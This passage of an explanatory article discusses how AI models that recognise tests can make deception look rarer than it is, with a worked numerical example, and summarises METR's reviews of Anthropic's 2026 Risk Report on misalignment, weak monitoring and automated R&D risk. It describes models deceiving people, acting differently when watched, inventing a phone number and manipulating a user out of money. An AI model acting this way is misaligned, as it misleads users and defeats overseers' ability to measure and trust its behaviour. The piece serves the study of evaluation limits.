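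These checks are useful, but they can detect suspicion only when the model writes it down. Suppose a model would deceive people in 20% of real situations but never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 75 of 100 runs, the researchers will see about five deceptions and report a rate of 5%. If it mentions its suspicion in only 25 of those 75 runs, excluding those 25 raises the measured rate to only 6.7%. The researchers might conclude that suspicion made little difference, even though it had lowered the measured rate from 20% to 5%.

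This difficulty weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. When Kimi invents a telephone number, researchers know that it can and sometimes will, but when a model refuses, they can't be sure that it would refuse outside the laboratory. More capable models will probably be better at spotting tests, so a falling rate of manipulation could mean that models have become more honest or that they recognise tests more often.

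### METR's review of Anthropic's models

Companies still have to decide whether to release a model despite these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Its reasons include that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely. One limitation it lists is that the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

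Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

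The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The judgement also concerns catastrophes, and a model that poses little risk of one could still be quite capable of tricking Maya out of £500.

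A risk that is low because models have limited capabilities may not stay low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that models would greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
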